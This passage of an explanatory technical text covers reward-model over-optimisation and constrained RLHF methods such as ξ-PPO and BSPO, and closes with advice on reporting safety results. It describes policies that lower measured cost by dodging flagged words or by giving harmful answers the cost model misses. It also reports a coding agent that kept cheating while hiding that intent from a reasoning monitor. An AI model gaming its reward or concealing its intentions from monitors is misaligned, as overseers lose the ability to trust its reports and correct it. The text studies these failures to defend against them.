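where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. If $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks when the program picks from about 12 answers. At about 1,400 answers, the whole gain is gone.

The fall in the gold score means that the proxy's errors are worse among the answers it rates highest. Independent, normally distributed noise would not cause a fall, because picking answers with higher proxy scores would select partly for noise but still raise true quality on average. Larger proxies and more training data improved the results. In these tests, a KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

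The safe distance depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1+2qM)\big)}.$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $q$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy adds risk without increasing the possible gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful KL by only about 2.3. If $q=1$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by about 10%.

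Constrained training partly limits over-optimisation of the cost model, because it pushes the policy less strongly to reduce cost once the policy is within budget. It keeps pushing the policy to increase the reward model's score, with no similar limit.

### Holding each reward at its useful maximum

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to limit the rewards as well. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two scores as rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply, and the intent score measures whether the reply has the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question. To judge true quality, they averaged several other measures of the text's quality and diversity.

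They first trained PPO on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases quality rose and then fell, and they called the reward score at which it peaked the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, they then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and found its highest point. The scores at that point differed from those at the two separate peaks.

The most successful version, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference while holding each score $J_i$ at its proxy point $h_i$:

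$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)=h_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Each score has a multiplier between −1 and 1, which rises while the score is below its target and falls while the score is above it. When the multiplier is negative, training pushes the score down. Another version, μ-PPO, only requires each score to reach its target, so its multipliers can't be negative. A third, All-PPO, maximises a weighted sum of the scores under the constraint that none exceeds its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues updated the multipliers using measured returns rather than the critics' predictions, because the predictions were too inaccurate early in training.

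ξ-PPO and μ-PPO reached higher quality than ordinary PPO over five random seeds, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. The comparison was fair in the number of tuning runs, since PPO's reward weights were the best from ten trial runs and the constrained methods also needed ten to find the proxy points. All-PPO did less well, probably because its training was unstable. The constraints held approximately, although μ-PPO drifted past the proxy point for intent. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO's quality was more stable than PPO's.

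The targets had to be accurate. Setting them 10% lower or higher reduced final quality, although the lower targets gave faster progress at first. The joint proxy points worked better than the separate ones. To avoid the ten preliminary runs, the team also tried a search that adjusts the targets during a single run of twice the usual length. It performed well, but some searches settled on a local optimum.

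All these versions need some access to the true measure of quality, which for a real chatbot means human ratings. The experiments also used a small model, only two rewards and automatic measures instead of human judgement.

### A later test of the proxy points

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a single learned reward. As the target for the proxy score, they used the most cautious value from several preliminary runs. The method held the proxy score near this target, but the gold score kept changing. Training was unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably.

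The result is plausible because many policies can have the same average score. A proxy point comes from the answers that the preliminary runs produced at that score, and a later policy can reach the same score with answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. Dai and colleagues found that the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when an answer contained only tokens likely under the reward model's training data, but on 58% when it contained at least one unlikely token.

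Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, has the critic assign a very low value to such tokens, which steers the policy towards answers that the reward model can judge. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three sizes of proxy. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, PPO beat the starting model in 51% of comparisons halfway through training and 47% at the end, although its proxy score kept rising. BSPO's win rate rose from 58% to 62%. The comparison with ξ-PPO is less conclusive, because Dai and colleagues used one reward instead of several and changed how ξ-PPO limits its multipliers.

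### Meeting the limit while the harm continues

A cost model can score harmless answers as unsafe and harmful answers as safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives two examples of harmless answers that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe, and attributes such errors to words like "lock picking" or "dangerous". A policy can lower its cost by avoiding those words, even if its answers become no safer.

Missed harm is worse, because maximising the reward can push the policy towards it. Suppose there are ten harmful ways to answer a dangerous request, all equally useful to the person asking. The cost model flags nine but misses the tenth, which uses technical jargon. A refusal earns no reward, so the best policy under a budget of zero always gives the tenth answer. Its measured cost is zero even though all its answers to that request are harmful.

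OpenAI researchers reported a real case of this kind in 2025. They penalised a coding agent whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough training, the agent still cheated at a substantial rate but no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

It is risky to check a policy with the cost model that trained it, or with a closely related one. For LARA, Chittepu and colleagues recommend checking the constraint with learned reward and cost models rather than GPT-4o-mini. But the models they used came from the research group that also produced the training labels, so the models and labels could share the same errors.

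Human labels on a sample of the final policy's answers can correct a judge's measured rate. If the judge flags a share $v$ of true violations and a share $f$ of harmless answers, and flags a share $w$ overall, the true rate is

$$p=\frac{w-f}{v-f}.$$

With $v=0.9$, $f=0.02$ and $w=0.025$, the true rate is about 0.6%. The labelled answers have to come from the final policy, because training may have taught it to produce violations that the judge misses, which would lower $v$. They should also include answers that the judge passed.

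### What benchmarks measure

In control tasks the simulator usually defines the cost, so the policy has no cost model to exploit. Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym, gives a separate reward and cost at every step. Its robots navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit, and researchers normally report the average return and average cost per episode. The average cost doesn't distinguish many brief contacts from a few long ones, and simulated contacts don't measure damage to a real machine.

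Return and cost need to be reported together, because a robot that never moves may have no cost, and one that ignores the hazards may earn the highest return. Results also need to show each random seed separately. Five training runs with costs of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 70 have an average of 24, which meets a limit of 25, although one run is at almost three times the limit. Even if all five runs had met the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of future runs that exceed it would be 45%. This uncertainty matters when judging a training method, but a team deploying a single policy can test that policy directly over many more episodes.

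Constraint violations during training matter when they can do damage, as with a physical robot or an agent with live tools. Even when training takes place in a simulator, the total number of violations is useful to anyone who wants to use the method on real equipment.

A report on a constrained policy should include:

- the budget, the definition of the cost, and whether the limit applies to an average, a share of answers or every run;
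- the reward and cost of the final policy together, with the result for each seed;
- the number of independent tests, the number of violations and the 95% upper bound;
- how the team chose the checkpoint, and whether the final test used prompts that played no part in that choice;
- the results for each important group of prompts, and how the test prompts differ from those expected in use;
- the number of answers per prompt and the sampling settings;
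- the judge's error rates on the final policy's answers, measured against human labels;
- the total violations during training, if they could have done damage.
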